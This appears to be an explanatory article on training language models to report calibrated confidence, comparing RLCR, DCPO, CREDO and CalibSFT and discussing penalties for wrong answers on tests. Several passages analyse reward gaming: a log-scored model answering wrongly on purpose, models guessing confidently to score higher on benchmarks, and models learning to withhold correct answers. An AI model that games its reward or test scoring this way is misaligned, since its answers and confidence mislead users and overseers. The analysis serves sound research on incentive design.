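Reasoning training offers a chance to reward confidence while the model is still learning to solve problems. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model earns the usual point for a right answer minus a Brier penalty. The table gives the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

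| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The model earns the most reward when its reported confidence, q, equals the chance p that its answer is right. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Writing a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence earns it zero.

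Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome instead of the Brier penalty. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate mistake reported at 0% would have a reward of zero. The model would therefore do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded penalty of the right size avoids this problem.

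The training questions for the base model Qwen2.5-7B required combining facts from several paragraphs, and two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs. After ordinary reasoning training, ECE and the Brier score both equalled the error rate of 0.37, as they would if the model reported 100% confidence every time. RLCR lowered ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC2 from 0.50 to 0.69, with accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. On six other tests, ECE was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model.

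Four other teams have since used RLCR as a baseline for their own methods. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reasoning training on the subject each model was trained in.

| Study and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
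| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

ECE fell in every comparison. Accuracy was lower in six of the seven, usually by 1 or 2 points, but remained well above its level before reasoning training wherever the studies report that level. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger loss, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that figure is for the 2024 AIME alone. Over their five tests, the average loss was about 1 point, or 4 points compared with the same GRPO model when it didn't have to state its confidence.

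The loss may be concentrated on hard problems. If a model reports its true chance of success, p, its expected reward under RLCR is p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR beat ordinary training on the three easier mathematics tests and did worse on the two hardest, where the model solved fewer than half the problems. But those two tests have only 30 problems each, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of answers could offset some of the effect.

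### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards, each of which affects only its own tokens. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual 1 or 0. The confidence tokens lose reward in proportion to the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is halfway between that answer's score and the success rate of the whole group. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

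On five mathematics tests, DCPO had an average ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B and 0.372 for the same model after GRPO. Its accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% that GRPO reached without stating confidence. On the larger Qwen3-14B, DCPO again had almost the same average accuracy as GRPO, and its ECE was 0.135, compared with 0.217 for GRPO.

However, DCPO's reward is flawed because it uses the absolute distance to the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The paper's proof of good calibration assumes one. In the example with six right answers, a model that couldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones would maximize its expected reward by reporting 87.5%, the more common target, even though only 75% of the answers are right. Using the squared distance would make 75% the best report.

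This may be one reason why other teams' results with DCPO differ. Wang and colleagues found an ECE of 0.122 with DCPO and 0.315 with ordinary training. But in Fan and colleagues' experiments, DCPO's ECE in mathematics was 0.217, slightly worse than GRPO's 0.199, although its AUROC2 was higher. The teams also used different prompts and tests.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the probability of the first relative to the second as the model's confidence, instead of asking the model for a number. Because this value varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly with a squared-error loss, without waiting for the model to try a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake, when it trains the answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics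 tests, from one training run of each method.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO without extra weight on surprises | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

Without the extra weighting, CREDO matched GRPO's accuracy and had better calibration and sensitivity. Adding the weighting also raised accuracy, so here a better confidence signal helped the model learn to solve problems. CREDO also beat GRPO on both accuracy and ECE in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 96% were right with CREDO and about 92% with GRPO, although part of that difference comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

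Wang and colleagues instead prepare the model before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model reports, so if a model nearly always reports 95%, training rarely reinforces 40%, even when 40% would earn a higher reward. Their method, CalibSFT, generates 50 answers to each question and sets a confidence target for each answer, again halfway between that answer's result and the success rate on the question. It then fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of answers at every target value. The model learns to give low confidence to its wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning behind them.

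Wang and colleagues tested five confidence-training methods with and without CalibSFT. Adding it improved ECE and AUROC2 for all five, both in mathematics and on general questions, and raised average accuracy by more than a percentage point. In mathematics, RLCR with CalibSFT reached 67.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.086, versus 64.2% and 0.315 for ordinary reasoning training. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE, but it also lowered AUROC2 on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

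### Do accuracy and calibration conflict by nature?

Ma and colleagues designed DCPO because they believe that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is over-confident. They reason that, among all the responses a model might write to one question, training for accuracy moves probability from wrong responses to right ones. If right responses tend to have higher confidence, this also raises the model's average confidence. An over-confident model needs lower average confidence to become calibrated, so they argue that progress on either goal worsens the other.

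The assumption that confidence and correctness are positively related is reasonable for a model with some metacognitive sensitivity. When confidence is uninformative, even this argument implies no conflict, and the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' GRPO model was nearly uninformative.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, with 90% confidence, and incorrectly the other half, with 80% confidence. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 85%, so it is over-confident by 35 points. If training then moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises to 86%. The proof treats this rise as worse calibration because it still compares confidence with 50%. But accuracy has risen to 60%, so over-confidence has fallen to 26 points.

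The same holds in general. Let d be the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x be the rise in accuracy:

change in over-confidence = d × x − x = −(1 − d) × x

The difference d equals 1 only if every right response has 100% confidence and every wrong one has 0%. Such a model isn't over-confident, so in this setting a gain in accuracy always reduces over-confidence. This reduction is mechanical and isn't evidence of better self-knowledge, but it means the argument doesn't establish a conflict.

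Rewarding accuracy and calibration together can still cause problems in training. Under RLCR, an answer given with 10% confidence earns 0.19 if right and −0.01 if wrong, so good reasoning gets little credit when the reported confidence is too low. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the two rewards in DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled. This supports keeping the rewards separate, but it doesn't show that the goals are incompatible, since the best policy under RLCR is both as accurate as possible and perfectly calibrated.

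CREDO and CalibSFT improved accuracy and calibration together, so one doesn't always come at the expense of the other. These studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most trained them on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. Improving both could be harder with larger models or questions that have no clear answer.

### Recovered knowledge or a new predictor

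A repaired confidence score might draw on information about reliability that was already in the model, or on a new predictor trained during the repair. Temperature scaling is the clearest example of the first, because it applies the same number to every answer and so can't add information about which answers are doubtful.

Fan and colleagues found similar evidence after reasoning training. A model that writes "0.9" has also given some probability to "0.8" and "0.7", and the researchers averaged over these possibilities without retraining the model. In mathematics, this raised the average AUROC2 of their GRPO models from 0.78 to 0.86, so the models had useful information that was missing from their written numbers. The separate predictor in the CREDO comparison reached 0.90 without any confidence reward for the answers, so a developer can get much of the benefit without changing how the model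 learns to reason.

Other results suggest that learned predictors rely partly on cues from their training subject. Lee and Lee report that an external predictor trained on Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC2 of 0.83 in mathematics but only 0.57 in other subjects. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a linear predictor using the ordinarily trained model's internal state reached only 0.55, while a second language model trained to judge the answers reached 0.66. The second model may have detected hard questions or weak reasoning from the text alone.

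Ma and colleagues conclude from the failure of their own predictor that reasoning training distorts a model's internal representations. But that predictor used only the probabilities of output tokens, not the internal state. Its AUROC2 of 0.575 was also well below the 0.749 that the same model's token confidence achieved without a predictor, so the predictor may simply have been poor.

Steyvers and colleagues based their fine-tuning targets on the consistency of the model's own answers, so the information came from the model. The model still had to learn through fine-tuning how to turn that information into a percentage. Training on one confidence task did not transfer to the other, which suggests that the model learned a separate routine for each.

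An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would freeze copies of a model from before and after reasoning training, then fit the same simple predictor to each copy's internal state using 50, 500 and 5,000 answers from one subject, each marked right or wrong. They would test the predictor on other subjects, using questions that both copies answer equally accurately. As a control, an unrelated model would read the same questions and answers and predict which answers were right. If the predictor needed only a few examples, worked in new subjects and beat the unrelated model, the original model probably already had information about which of its answers were right. If the predictor needed thousands of examples and did no better than the unrelated model, it would have learned to estimate difficulty from those examples. Comparing the two copies would show whether reasoning training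 had destroyed any of the model's information about its own accuracy.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Even after a developer restores a model's calibration, competing models can score higher by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep stating falsehoods confidently because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They want to change the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on, because adding a few tests for made-up facts would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

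Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. Answering is worthwhile when p − k(1 − p) is above zero, which gives the break-even confidence:

p = k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 75%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (Kalai and colleagues' paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but that penalty breaks even at 67%.)

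Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 90% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong on average. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it averages 54 right and 6 wrong. With one point per right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, answering everything scores higher, 66 to 54. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, answering everything scores −36 and declining the hard questions scores 36.

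A single penalty only trains a model to separate answers that are more than 75% likely to be correct from those that are less likely, so it can't make the model calibrated at every level. A test with many different penalties comes closer. RLCR's reward is in effect an average over all possible penalties, because it scores the model as if it had answered at every threshold below its reported confidence and declined at every threshold above it.

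Penalties also increase the effect of marking errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer because its wording is missing from the list of accepted ones. Under ordinary scoring, the model loses 1 point to that error. With a penalty of 3, it loses 4, and a model trained on such scores would learn to withhold correct answers.
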